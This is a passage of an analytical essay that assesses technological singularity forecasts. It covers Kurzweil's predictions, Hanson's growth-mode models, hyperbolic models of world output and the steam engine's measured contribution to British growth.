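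The forecast failed. But by 2023, researchers using implanted electrodes and AI had enabled paralysed people to communicate at 60 to 80 words a minute, about half the speed of ordinary conversation. The trend was a poor guide to the date, and the obstacle Nordmann described proved easier to get around than he suggested.

### Allen's complexity brake

In 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves criticized Kurzweil's forecast over software. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* sets out their argument that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. In their view, to get that software, researchers must understand the brain in detail, duplicate a brain, or build something equivalent from scratch. They thought none of these was likely by 2045.

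Their main reason was a "complexity brake". The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes them as saying that understanding the structure of the brain "is getting harder as we learn more", because researchers keep finding more variation among neurons. If so, better scanners could produce exponentially more data while understanding improved slowly.

In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen seemed not to have read the 2005 book and had cited only the 2001 essay. Five years earlier, Kurzweil had answered a similar objection by arguing that the brain's design is vastly simpler than the finished organ, because it must fit into the human genome, which holds only about 30 to 100 million bytes once repetition is removed. This does limit how complicated the initial plan can be, but it doesn't make the plan easy to read, since biologists would also have to understand the years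 of growth and experience a genome needs to produce a brain.

Since 2011, AI has advanced with far less knowledge of the brain than either Allen or Kurzweil expected. Neuroscientists still can't explain in detail how the brain thinks, so the brake may well be real. But AI companies avoided it by training large neural networks on huge amounts of text and other data, which was a version of the third option, building something from scratch. Kurzweil had at least mentioned this approach, since his 2001 essay proposed training "massively parallel neural nets" to understand language.

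### How the forecasts have fared

Scores for Kurzweil's predictions depend heavily on who sets the standard. The table uses the thresholds in his own 2001 essay and counts a forecast as right only if the event happened by the stated date. The last row shows the later version of his 2029 forecast.

| Forecast | What happened by December 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Supercomputers match one brain by 2010 | The first passed 2 × 10^16 calculations per second in 2013 | Three years late |
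| $1,000 of computing matches one brain by 2020 or 2023 | A $1,600 graphics card from 2022 did about 8 × 10^13 | Wrong |
| Moore's law ends by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits take over | Chips kept improving, more slowly, and most processors are still largely flat | Partly right |
| Computers read and model documents in the 2010s | Language models could answer questions about long texts by about 2020 | Roughly right |
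| Tiny robots can scan the brain from inside by 2030 | Nobody is close to building them | Very unlikely |
| Machines can do everything a person can by 2029 | They outperform experts at much intellectual work, but not at everything | Open |

A more generous judge could rate this record higher. In 2006 Kurzweil used a lower estimate of the brain's power, 10^16, and supercomputers reached that in 2011, a year late. The graphics card delivered about 400 times less computing per dollar than the forecast required, but his formula gives that level for about 2016, so hardware was roughly seven years behind schedule. The gap is smaller for the low-precision arithmetic that AI systems mostly use.

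Fisher and Severini cite the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who observed in 2007 that most of his colleagues were deeply sceptical of Kurzweil's outlook. Kurzweil's 2029 forecast looks far more plausible in late 2026 than it did then, even though the brain scans he expected to make it possible never arrived.

### What trend forecasting can support

A forecaster can predict a trend correctly and still be wrong about its social consequences. In The Kurzweil Library's *Postscript Re*, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier recalls that *Time* magazine once extrapolated productivity growth to predict that people would receive a stipend of $30,000 to $40,000 in 1966 dollars. Productivity did keep growing exponentially, but the stipend never came. Lanier's possible reasons include public opposition to nuclear power, unequal wealth and the belief that people ought to work for a living.

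Fisher and Severini found an even earlier example. The American historian Henry Adams noticed that coal output kept doubling, turned this into a "Law of Acceleration" in 1904, and later extended it to human thought. Adams predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

Fisher and Severini see disputes like the one between Kurzweil and Modis as mostly about assumptions. Both men treat the whole history of technology as a single process, but they disagree about which curve it follows. An S-curve makes sense for the share of people online, which can't exceed 100 per cent. History as a whole has no such maximum, and the events that matter most, such as wars or unexpected discoveries, come from outside the model.

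Fisher and Severini perhaps go too far in likening confidence in these forecasts to faith. After two decades, Kurzweil's hardware formula was off by only about seven years, which is impressive for a curve fitted to 49 machines. It worked fairly well because it tracked one measurable quantity that many companies were spending heavily to improve. His forecasts about brain scanning had no comparable record behind them.

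That spending also makes it harder to describe progress as following a law. Nordmann pointed out that Moore's law held partly because chipmakers adopted it as a plan and paid for the research needed to meet it. Fisher and Severini see a similar effect in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks. Companies and governments that believe AGI is inevitable race to build it first, which makes it more likely to arrive. If machines match people by 2029, the forecast may have helped cause this.

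## Farming and industry counted as singularities, 2000–2020

Kurzweil and his critics argued about a future event, but Robin Hanson proposed that singularities had already happened at least twice, first with farming and then with industry. In *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, Hanson (2000) told the Extropians' mailing list about a short paper in which he "basically" predicted another within the next century.

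In IEEE Spectrum, he defined a singularity as "an overwhelming departure from prior trends" followed by uneven and very rapid change. The cases he counted also meet a stricter test, since each switch to faster growth took less time than the economy had previously taken to double. For example, output had been doubling every 900 years before industry took over within a few centuries.

### Growth modes

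*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) looks for "growth modes", Hanson's term for long periods of steady growth, in economic historian Bradford DeLong's estimates of world output. Nobody recorded output for most of human history, so DeLong estimated it from population estimates, assuming that poor populations grow faster when income per person is higher. Hanson replaced the figures for the earliest periods with newer ones from genetics, which suggest that about 10,000 human ancestors were alive two million years ago. The resulting dataset had 54 data points.

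The simplest version of his model adds several exponential terms together:

Y = A₁ × 2^(t/D₁) + A₂ × 2^(t/D₂) + …

where Y is world output, t is the year, each D is the doubling time of one mode, and each A sets that mode's size. Every term grows at a constant rate, but the total speeds up. Suppose that a new sector makes up 1 per cent of the economy and doubles every 15 years, while the rest doubles every 900. At first the whole economy grows by about 0.12 per cent a year. A century later the new sector has nearly caught up with the old one, and growth is about 2.3 per cent a year, almost 20 times as fast.

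Hanson needed four terms to fit the data. One of them, with a doubling time of 58 years, was hard to interpret, and seemed to be there only because a plain sum makes the start of industry too abrupt. His preferred model combines the modes in a way that allows for slow transitions:

Y = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x is the output of the old mode, y is the output of the new one, and a controls how abruptly the new one takes over. If a is 1, the formula gives x + y. A higher value makes the transition sharper, and a value between 0 and 1 makes it more gradual. In the best fit, a is 2.4 for the arrival of farming and 0.094 for industry. Hanson's explanation is that farmers and hunters competed for the same land, whereas better farming freed workers for industry, and industrial technology improved farms.

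| Mode | Doubling time, plain sum | Doubling time, preferred model | Speed-up in preferred model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 224,000 years | – |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years | 246 times |
| Unnamed | 58 years | – | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years | 144 times |

Both of Hanson's growth-mode models had an average error of less than 2 per cent. The best hyperbolic curve had an average error of 10 per cent and reached infinity in 2004. This comparison somewhat favors Hanson's models, because each has eight adjustable numbers and a simple hyperbola has two or three.

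### An economy that doubles in weeks

Hanson then asked what another such jump would do. In his preferred model, the industrial economy doubles every 6.3 years, or 329 weeks. Dividing that by the two past speed-up factors, 144 and 246, gives a new doubling time of 2.3 or 1.3 weeks. An economy that doubled every two weeks would grow about 67 million-fold in a year.

The world economy has never doubled in 6.3 years. In the preferred model, industry is still taking over. Its contribution overtakes that of the old mode only in 2020, when growth should be halfway between the two modes' rates, or about 5.5 per cent a year. According to *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, by the economist David Roodman (2020), world output doubled between 2000 and 2019, growing about 3.7 per cent a year. So the economy has grown noticeably more slowly than the model requires.

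The same calculation with the plain sum gives answers from about three weeks to four years. The forecast in IEEE Spectrum, a doubling time of "a week to a month", also seems to depend on the 6.3 years. Dividing the article's own figure of 15 years by its speed-ups of 60 and 250 gives between three weeks and three months.

Hanson's estimate changed considerably. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, Hanson (1998) put the next doubling time between one month and four years. In the December version of the later paper, Hanson (2000) wrote that the evidence "weakly suggests" a doubling time measured in days. After the 2008 article came out, Hanson said its opening was a bit too bold, since his draft had said only that such a change "may" come.

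Even with the right model, there would be only two past economic speed-ups to learn from. Hanson also used a third, from the growth of animal brains to the growth of the hunting population, but brain size isn't economic output. He assumed that past and future speed-ups are random draws from the same distribution. If so, the chance that the next one falls between the two economic ones is one in three.

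His method can also be tested on the past. Someone in 1700 who knew that farming had made growth 246 times faster could have divided the 909-year doubling time by the same factor and predicted an economy that doubles every 3.7 years. That is about four times too fast, but much closer than a prediction of no change.

The predicted dates are even less well supported. Hanson supposed that each mode might last for a similar number of doublings. Hunting had about nine and farming seven or eight, while industry has already had at least nine, so on that assumption a new mode is overdue. If industry lasts for 16 doublings, as the growth of brains did, the date moves to the 2070s. Other versions of the calculation give dates from 1963 to 2162.

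His models did better on a forecast within the current mode. Using only data up to 1900, the plain sum predicted that output would grow 35-fold over the next century, and the preferred model predicted 22-fold. Output grew 37-fold.

Hanson expected the next growth mode to come from machines that replace human workers. Wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries, so cheap substitutes for workers would affect the whole economy, unlike an improvement to a single industry. A post to the Extropians' list, *Robin Hanson: The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, noted a tension with one of his earlier essays, which had concluded that a single new technology was unlikely to push the economy quickly into very fast growth because the world takes a long time to absorb even something as useful as the computer. Machine workers might resolve this tension by absorbing new technology themselves,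 but Hanson's growth curves can't show whether they would.

### The view that the singularity is over

Hanson counted the industrial revolution as one of several singularities. Cosma Shalizi's 2010 post, *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone*, treated it as the only one and gave a checklist of six features, some of which fit the industrial revolution much better than others. DeLong (2013), in *As Cosma Shalizi Says, "The Singularity Is in Our Past"*, agreed with Shalizi and dated the singularity from 1776 to 1914.

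**Exponential but unpredictable technology.** The growth was real, with the number of scientific journals doubling about every 15 years from 1750, according to Hanson. Shalizi adds that even geniuses failed to extrapolate it, which is fair for particular inventions. Total output was easier to extrapolate, judging by the plain sum's forecast from 1900, though Hanson chose that model with hindsight.

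Farming and industry best fit the sense of "singularity" as a disorienting change in how people live and think. DeLong argues that before 1800 the economy changed so slowly that a historian had to look across perhaps 500 years to see a difference. Since about 1750 it has changed fast enough to drive the rest of history.

By 1918, railways and the telegraph had gone a long way towards ending the old limits of space and time, but not everywhere. The science-fiction writer Terry Bisson, who also argued that the singularity has already happened, describes his mother's childhood in Kentucky in the early twentieth century. The nearest city was 30 miles away, a night's trip by steamboat. Later she flew to New York in three hours.

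Industrialization connected people to machines much more loosely than the fusion Vinge and Kurzweil envisioned, in which machines would become part of a person's mind. Factory workers had to keep pace with machines, and DeLong notes that most farmers and manufacturing workers in rich places now control machines instead of making things by hand.

Markets and bureaucracies, Shalizi's examples of vast systems that process information, became larger and faster in the nineteenth century. They weren't new, since ancient Rome and China already had officials who could carry out a census.

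A drive to expand doesn't distinguish the nineteenth century from earlier transitions. It fits empires and world trade well, but farmers had already been displacing hunters for thousands of years.

The three writers also disagree about when the singularity ended. Much of Bisson's evidence is radio, television and air travel, which spread after Shalizi's end date of 1918. DeLong thinks the transformation is still incomplete. When he wrote, only 10 per cent of people lived in countries where income per person was above $20,000 a year.

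Bisson also predicted that progress would follow an S-curve, and he thought it had already begun to level off, with recent inventions merely refining older ones, as the iPod refined the record player. One of his reasons was that computers would never output anything they hadn't been programmed to. That now looks wrong, because AI systems often produce answers that their makers didn't know. DeLong says more cautiously that people may never again see such a profound change happen so quickly. If world output began to double every few years, both predictions would look mistaken.

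### One accelerating curve

A rival view of the same history is that growth has sped up continuously as the economy has become larger, without separate modes. Farming and industry would then be bumps on a single hyperbolic curve, much like von Foerster's curve for population.

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, suggests that such a curve arises because more people produce more inventions, which in turn feed more people. This loop works because one person's use of an idea doesn't stop anyone else from using it. Each extra worker adds less to output than the last, but in the model this only slows the loop, and the population's growth rate still rises in proportion to its size.

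Kremer tested this on population estimates going back to one million BC. *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (Jones 1999) lists the ancient and medieval figures, and Equitable Growth gives the later ones. The table's last column shows how fast population would have grown if its growth rate had always been proportional to its size, calibrated to 1850–1950.

| Period | Population at start (millions) | Yearly growth | Yearly growth if proportional |
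|---|---|---|---|
| 5000–4000 BC | 5 | 0.034% | 0.003% |
| 1000–500 BC | 50 | 0.14% | 0.03% |
| AD 1–1000 | 170 | 0.04% | 0.10% |
| 1500–1750 | 425 | 0.21% | 0.26% |
| 1850–1950 | 1,200 | 0.73% | 0.73% |

Growth rose with population over the whole span. But in the first period it was about eleven times the rate predicted by the rule, and in the first thousand years AD it was less than half the predicted rate. Growth in that millennium was also slower than in 1000–500 BC, when there were far fewer people.

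Kremer's other test, which doesn't need a long series of dates, compares societies that had no contact with one another. Those with larger initial populations later had faster technological change and population growth. This is good evidence that population size matters, but there were only a few such societies, and they differed in other ways, such as which animals they could domesticate.

In Kremer's basic model everyone stays at subsistence, which is no longer true. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) lets the surplus per person above subsistence rise in proportion to population. If population follows 1/(T−t), the total surplus then follows 1/(T−t)², which rises even faster. This fits estimates of world output up to 1973.

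Johansen and Sornette (*Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, 2001) and Roodman also estimated when their curves would reach infinity.

| Work | Data | Date of singularity | Treatment of chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kremer | Population, one million BC to 1990 | None | Independent errors around the curve |
| Johansen and Sornette | Population and output since year 0, share prices since 1790 | 2052, give or take 10 years | Mostly a regular pattern |
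| Roodman | Output, 10,000 BC to 2019 | 2047, give or take 16 years | Random shocks that affect later growth |

Johansen and Sornette first fitted a plain curve to population, which put the singularity in 2078. They thought that date unreliable because the data swing widely around the curve. They then treated the swings as waves that shorten as the singularity approaches, each lasting a little over a third as long as the one before. Adding the waves moved the date to 2056 and cut the typical error to about a quarter. Repeating the fit with a few data points added or removed gave the range in the table, although the version that stopped in 1970 differed from the rest. The formula has seven adjustable numbers, so it could fit a short series closely whether or not the waves are real.

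A related formula for the Dow Jones share index predicted a singularity in 2053, with the index reaching 36,000–40,000 in 2018–2020 and 100,000 in 2026. The index first closed above 36,000 in 2021 and above 40,000 in 2024, and in December 2026 it is far below 100,000.

Johansen and Sornette interpreted the date as a change of regime, not a moment when anything would become infinite. They thought the change could begin decades earlier, and took the slowdown in population growth after 1970 as a sign that it had begun. This makes their central claim hard to refute, because continued acceleration would have supported it and they counted deceleration as support too.

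Roodman handled chance more carefully. In his model the growth rate is proportional to output raised to the power B, plus random shocks. He estimates B at about 0.55, so an economy ten times as large tends to grow about 3.5 times as fast. Each shock changes the size of the economy and therefore its later growth. He plotted 20 simulated histories starting in 10,000 BC. In one of them output exploded by 3000 BC, and in others it still hadn't by AD 5000. In simulations starting from 2019, the median date of the explosion was 2047. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* uses the same model and gives an even chance that world output will be growing by at least 30 per cent a year by 2043.

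Roodman also used the model to test whether industry broke the trend. He fitted it to data up to 1700 and simulated the next 120 years. Actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95 per cent of the simulations. He repeated the test for other dates, each time using all the earlier data. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile of the simulations. If the model were right, there would be only about a 1 per cent chance of three such results in a row among his 14 tests. In all four tests for dates since 1990, output was low compared with the simulations. So the model fits ten thousand years of growth well on average, but fits badly in the last two centuries, when the data are best.

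These results also count against *Explaining the Mechanism of Growth in the Past Two Million Years* (2017), which argues that the industrial revolution did not shape the path of growth at all.

Falling birth rates are a likely reason for the recent slowdown (Davidson, 2021, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*). Once people in richer countries began to have fewer children, more output no longer led to more people, and Kremer's loop weakened.

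### How much the early data can show

Alexander wrote that an ancient Egyptian economist with modern methods could have plotted the trend and predicted infinite growth around the early twenty-first century. Even today's data aren't good enough for that. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, traced Kremer's estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to "a single speculative paragraph" in a book from decades earlier. DeLong's output series relies on similar population figures, so it isn't independent evidence.

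Garfinkel found very little support for the claim that the economy's growth rate had been roughly proportional to its size from the start of farming until the twentieth century. Growth clearly sped up in the centuries around the industrial revolution, but a single transition explains that at least as well as a trend thousands of years old. The better archaeological data were, if anything, weakly in tension with the trend. He also thought Kremer's model probably exaggerates how much innovation drove growth before industry.

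A small error in the early population figures can make the apparent acceleration disappear. With Kremer's figures, population grew by 0.037 per cent a year from 10,000 BC to AD 1 and by 0.061 per cent a year from then until 1500. If the population in AD 1 was 255 million instead of 170 million, the rates become 0.042 and 0.034 per cent, which means growth slowed. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, who defended continuous acceleration in the comments on Garfinkel's post, accepted that the early figures could easily be wrong by this much.

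Christiano argued that losing these figures weakens both sides' arguments. Hanson's three modes have more adjustable numbers than a hyperbola, and they fit the reliable data since 1500 badly, because growth rose over several centuries instead of jumping. However, industry reached different countries at different times, so a sharp transition in each could still look gradual in world totals.

In a reply posted under *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman said Garfinkel had tested too narrow a claim. Strict proportionality means B is 1, but any B above 0 leads to a singularity if the trend continues. He agreed that growth may have sped up in separate episodes, but pointed out that this doesn't rule out a singularity either. Suppose the next mode doubles output every two weeks for eight doublings, and each later mode has the same number of doublings but is 150 times as fast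 as the one before. The first would last 16 weeks, the second less than a day, and the third under eight minutes. Infinitely many modes would fit into about 16 weeks and one day. Hanson expected physical limits to stop such a series early.

AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020) lists the work of Hanson, Roodman and Garfinkel but takes no position. The group said it hadn't investigated the question. The page adds only a "very crude" graph of doubling time against the size of the economy, on which the industrial revolution appears almost exactly on trend.

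This is compatible with Roodman's result. On a logarithmic graph where doubling times fall from 10,000 years to 20, a factor of 500, growth twice as fast as the trend would move a point by only about a ninth of the graph's height. Over a century, though, the same difference would have a large effect on output. In *A note on historical economic growth*, Holden Karnofsky considers the past a reasonable but ambiguous fit with accelerating growth, which seems about right.

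### What the growth sense gains and loses

Defining a singularity by economic growth gives forecasters past cases to learn from and lets them describe how the next one would start. Hanson wrote that if the next singularity came on as gradually as industry did, output would be doubling every year within three years of the first clear departure from normal growth. Two years after that, output might have grown a million-fold. World output shows no such departure as of December 2026.

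However, the past cases exist only if there were separate modes. If Roodman's hyperbolic curve is closer to the truth, farming and industry were parts of one long acceleration, and there are no earlier speed-ups to average. Hanson's view also implies that growth should stay steady until a new mode appears, while the hyperbolic view implies that it should keep rising. The slow, steady growth since 1990 favours either Hanson's view or a third possibility, that the acceleration is over for good.

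If farming and industry count as singularities, a singularity is no longer a unique event. The next would be at least the third, and Hanson thought it might be the fifth if the growth of the early universe and of animal brains also count. Nor is a singularity unknowable, since historians can explain the industrial revolution and Hanson described the next era in advance. He predicted that wages would fall to what it costs to keep a machine running, that interest rates would be about as high as growth rates, and that some machine workers might have bodies a few millimetres tall. These predictions may be wrong, but he could hardly have attempted them if he thought the next era was beyond human understanding.

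The past cases are also weak evidence about superhuman minds. Factory owners had much the same brains as farmers and hunters, so both transitions show how much an economy can speed up without a large change in intelligence. A commenter on Hanson's blog suggested that only one earlier event might compare with the arrival of AI, the evolution of humans, after which thoughts could spread through words rather than genes. Vinge had also compared the arrival of AI to the rise of humans. But forecasters can't extrapolate from a single case with no measured speed-up.

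## How large a change the steam engine made

Hanson counted industry as a whole as a singularity. In the modest sense of the word, a single machine can be one, and the usual example is the steam engine. It is a useful example because economic historians have estimated how much steam added to British growth in each period from 1760 to 1910.

### A singularity in everyday speech

Writers on fiction and popular science apply the word freely. TV Tropes counts both steam and the transistor, which made radios portable, as "soft singularities". io9's *Why the Singularity isn't going to happen* calls penicillin, factory machinery and dynamos "Singularity-level technology". Sutherland (2014), in *Singularities in the rearview mirror*, quotes the novelist Jo Walton as saying that George Eliot "had lived through a singularity", because the railway had transformed the world Eliot grew up in.

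All this shows how people speak, not how large the change was. A reply to Shalizi in The New Atlantis objected that if people can fail to notice a singularity, or can debate whether it happened, it can't be the one that believers hope for. This objection is fair for the superhuman sense of the term. But someone who calls the steam engine a singularity claims only that it changed society a great deal, which historians can check.

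### From mine pumps to steamships

Thomas Newcomen built the first commercially successful steam engine in 1712. Steam filled a cylinder, a jet of cold water condensed the steam, and atmospheric pressure pushed a piston into the partial vacuum. The engine burned about 30 pounds of coal to deliver one horsepower for an hour. *Stationary steam power in the United Kingdom, 1800–70* (Bottomley, 2024) explains that it was therefore worth running only where coal was almost free, as at a coal mine, or where the product was valuable enough to cover the cost of fuel, as at the tin and copper mines of Cornwall.

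In 1769 James Watt patented an engine that condensed the steam in a separate vessel. This kept the cylinder hot and cut coal consumption to about 12.5 pounds. Almost all engines still pumped water. According to Technics History's *The Steam Revolution* (2021), factories that had an engine usually used it to lift water, which then turned a waterwheel as it ran back down. Engines that turned a shaft directly arrived in the 1780s, and Merchants and Mechanics' *The Steam Engine* (2018) dates the first steam-driven cotton mill to 1785.

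Cornish engineers developed high-pressure engines early in the nineteenth century because coal was expensive in Cornwall. These engines were uneconomic in textile mills until a better boiler was invented in the early 1840s. High pressure cut coal consumption to about 5 pounds per horsepower-hour by the middle of the century and 2 pounds by the early twentieth century.

Steam transport developed over the same period. The Liverpool and Manchester railway opened in 1830, and Britain had about 7,000 miles of track by the early 1850s. A ship first crossed the Atlantic under continuous steam in 1838, but early steamships had to carry so much coal that they had little room for cargo. Steam voyages from Britain to California and the Far East became viable only by the 1890s.

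*Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2004) gives the following figures for Britain. The costs are not adjusted for inflation, and those from 1800 on are for a textile mill near cheap coal.

| Year | Steam (horsepower) | Water (horsepower) | Wind (horsepower) | Yearly cost of one steam horsepower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760 | 5,000 | 70,000 | 10,000 | £33.50 |
| 1800 | 35,000 | 120,000 | 15,000 | £20.40 |
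| 1830 | 165,000 | 165,000 | 20,000 | £20.40 |
| 1870 | 2,060,000 | 230,000 | 10,000 | £8.00 |
| 1907 | 9,659,000 | 178,000 | 5,000 | £4.00 (in 1910) |

Steam did not supply as much power as water until 1830, 61 years after Watt's patent. The cost of a steam horsepower in a mill had not fallen over the last thirty of those years.

### Measuring steam's contribution

The economic historian Nick von Tunzelmann made the first careful estimate in a 1978 book on steam power and British industry. *Assessing the role of steam power in the first industrial revolution* (Bruland and Smith, 2013) explains that he used a method pioneered by Robert Fogel to calculate a "social saving", the extra cost of producing the same output with the next best technology. According to Bottomley, von Tunzelmann found that water and wind could have replaced every stationary steam engine in Britain in 1800 at a cost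 of about 0.2 per cent of national income. *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2002) cites another of his estimates, that national income in 1800 would have been only about 0.1 per cent lower without Watt's engine. The British economy was then growing by about 1.7 per cent a year, or 0.2 per cent roughly every six weeks.

These estimates are for a single year. To follow steam over a century and a half, Crafts used growth accounting, which divides economic growth among its sources. He counted two ways in which steam could raise output per worker. Each worker could have more steam power to use, and steam power could become cheaper to produce:

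steam's contribution = (steam's share of income × growth in steam power per worker) + yearly saving from cheaper steam power

Steam's share of income means the return owners earned on their engines. The formula uses it because, in a competitive economy, businesses buy engines until the extra output from one more only just covers its cost. If owners earn 2 per cent of national income from their engines, 10 per cent more engines should therefore raise output by about 0.2 per cent. The saving is a share of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces.

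For stationary engines between 1870 and 1910, the calculation goes like this:

1. In the prices of 1900, the yearly cost of one horsepower fell from £7.90 to £4.00, a saving of £3.90.
2. Britain had 9.659 million steam horsepower at the end of the period, so the total saving was £37.7 million, or 1.84 per cent of GDP.
3. Spread over 40 years, that is about 0.05 per cent a year.
4. Steam power per worker grew by 3.9 per cent a year and engines earned 2.2 per cent of national income. Multiplying these gives about 0.09 per cent a year.
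5. The two parts add up to 0.14 per cent a year.

Over the whole 40 years, stationary engines therefore raised output per worker by about 6 per cent. The second step overstates steam's contribution, because it applies the saving to all the power that people used in 1910, and they would have bought much less at the 1870 price. Applying the saving to the horsepower of 1870 instead gives about £8 million, roughly a fifth as much.

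Crafts made similar estimates for railways and steamships and added them together.

| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | Steamships | Total (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | – | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | – | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.31 |

Steam contributed most to growth in output per worker between 1850 and 1870, about a century after Watt's patent, and most of that contribution came from railways. Compounded, its contributions raised output per worker by about 1 per cent between 1760 and 1830 and by about 29 per cent between 1760 and 1910. Even at its peak, steam added less per year than the 0.68 per cent that Crafts attributes to computers and telecommunications in the United States between 1974 and 1990.

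### A small engine in a large revolution

The traditional view is very different. In the lecture *The Revolution in Mechanical Power*, Munro (2012) calls coal and steam power together the "very heart and essence" of the industrial revolution in Britain. The revolution itself was large. Clark (2002), in *The British Industrial Revolution, 1760-1860*, notes that in the roughly eighty years after 1780 the British population nearly tripled, average income more than doubled, and farming fell from just under half of national output to just under a fifth.

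Allen (2005) estimates that British output per worker rose by 37 per cent between 1800 and 1840. Steam was too small a part of the economy to have directly caused much of this growth, and on Crafts's figures it accounts for about a twelfth. Between 1800 and 1830, steam power per worker grew by 3.9 per cent a year, but engines earned only 0.4 per cent of national income, so their growth added less than 0.02 per cent a year to output per worker.

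Much of the rest came from other inventions. Von Tunzelmann pointed out that all the major advances in textile machinery had originally used other forms of power. Manchester and Birmingham had grown into industrial centres with the help of canals before the railways arrived. Crafts found that new technology as a whole accounted for the entire acceleration in output per worker, so invention was important even though his estimate for steam was low. Steam was one of many inventions, and a minor one until about 1830.

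### What the accounting leaves out

Bottomley argues that these estimates are too low, for two reasons. The first is that historians have undercounted the engines. He counted those in Suffolk, a farming county, using manufacturers' registers, newspapers, tax records and directories. The official return for 1870 recorded 1,792 horsepower in the county, but he found 5,186. The return omitted whole sectors, such as flour milling, and inspectors missed many engines in the sectors they were supposed to cover. Scaling up from Suffolk, Bottomley estimates that the United Kingdom had about 3.3 million horsepower of steam capacity in 1870, 60 per cent more than the earlier estimate.

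A correction of this size makes little difference to the growth accounts. Raising the contribution of stationary engines in 1850–70 by 60 per cent would increase it from 0.12 to 0.19 per cent a year, and steam's total contribution from 0.41 to 0.48 per cent.

His other, stronger argument is that social savings are calculated as if steam and water were interchangeable, but for some jobs steam had no substitute at any realistic price. From 1875, four steam pumping stations with a combined 2,528 horsepower moved London's sewage out of the city. A good waterwheel of the time delivered about 40 horsepower, so the same work would have taken more than 60 of them, and Bottomley doubts that London's small rivers had a suitable site for even one. In 1858, an adviser told the market town of Bury St Edmunds that its river didn't fall steeply enough to pump its drinking water, a job that took a steam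 engine of only about 8 horsepower.

Bottomley cites research that attributes up to 60 per cent of the fall in urban death rates in England between 1861 and 1900 to spending on sanitation. National income doesn't measure longer lives, so most of this benefit is missing from the growth accounts. The economic historian Tim Leunig makes a similar point about leisure travel. If a railway saves holidaymakers time that they value at a billion dollars, they are better off by that amount, even if none of it appears in the national accounts.

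Nearly all of these examples come from after 1840, so they don't show that steam was central to the early industrial revolution. Suffolk had only 16 documented engines in 1837. The examples make steam look more important in the period when Crafts had already found it most important. Crafts also thought that any unmeasured benefits, such as larger factories and more specialised trade, would mostly come after 1850.

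Growth accounting also can't measure how much slower growth would have been without steam. If nobody had invented the engine, investors would have put their money into something else, perhaps better waterwheels and more canals, so the accounts overstate what steam added. They could also understate it, because cities without pumped water might have stopped growing, and nobody has worked out which error is larger.

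### Growth, surprise, permanence and understanding

A singularity might differ from an ordinary invention by making the economy grow faster, surprising people, being impossible to undo, being impossible to understand, or reinforcing itself.

Steam contributed to a singularity in the growth sense but was too weak to be one by itself. According to Crafts, annual growth in British GDP rose from 0.6 per cent between 1760 and 1780 to 2.4 per cent between 1831 and 1873. His figures imply that output per worker grew by about 1.15 per cent a year in the later period, and steam supplied roughly a quarter of that. If steam had been the only source of growth, output per worker would have taken about 170 years to double, even at the peak rate of 1850–70.

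The steam engine does better when the test is surprise. Clark writes that people neither foresaw the industrial revolution nor understood it at the time. In 1798, for example, the economist Thomas Malthus argued that population growth would always drag living standards back down, just as Britain was starting to escape this trap. According to io9, many people expected industry to bring a new age of leisure, and the pollution and ruined lives in Manchester shocked Friedrich Engels in the 1840s. The largest surprise may have been the effect of burning coal on the climate. However, surprise is an easy test to pass. Penicillin also passes it, since few people expected bacteria to evolve resistance.

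*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) proposes judging whether a change is permanent by its practical irreversibility, meaning that no group could reverse it, whatever the group's will, knowledge and resources. The steam engine itself doesn't meet this standard, because electric motors and diesel engines replaced it in most factories, trains and ships. Steam does meet it through its consequences, however. It made possible cities of several million people, which cannot go back to wells and cesspits without enormous loss of life, whatever drives the pumps.

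The steam engine fails the test of incomprehensibility, because historians can explain its effects. Clark's remark about contemporaries does not contradict this. They lacked statistics and hindsight, but unlike Vinge's goldfish, they had the mental ability to understand the change.

### Coal pumps and Good's machine

The growth of steam power was partly self-reinforcing. Newcomen's engines drained coal mines, which allowed deeper mining and produced more coal, and plentiful coal made it worthwhile to run more engines. Better transport then extended this effect to places without mines. In Suffolk, steam power began to double every six or seven years after 1837, which Bottomley links to cheaper coal from improved coastal shipping. By 1870, British coal mines had steam engines totaling about 500,000 horsepower.

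This differs from the loop in Good's argument, in which machines design better machines, and each machine is better than the last at designing the next. A mine pump helps produce coal, which lets people run more engines of the same kind but doesn't improve their design.

A loop that only multiplies engines should produce roughly exponential growth, and the horsepower figures fit that pattern well. British steam power grew by about 5 per cent a year between 1760 and 1830, 6.5 per cent between 1830 and 1870, and 4 per cent between 1870 and 1907. Over the whole period it doubled about every 13 or 14 years. The growth rate fell after 1870, whereas under hyperbolic growth it would have kept rising.

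Engines helped people improve engines in one indirect way. Scientists who wanted to know how engines worked helped to develop the theory of heat, and from about 1850 engineers could use this theory to understand why high pressure saves coal. But people still did the thinking at human speed, and they took nearly two centuries to cut coal consumption from 30 pounds to 2.

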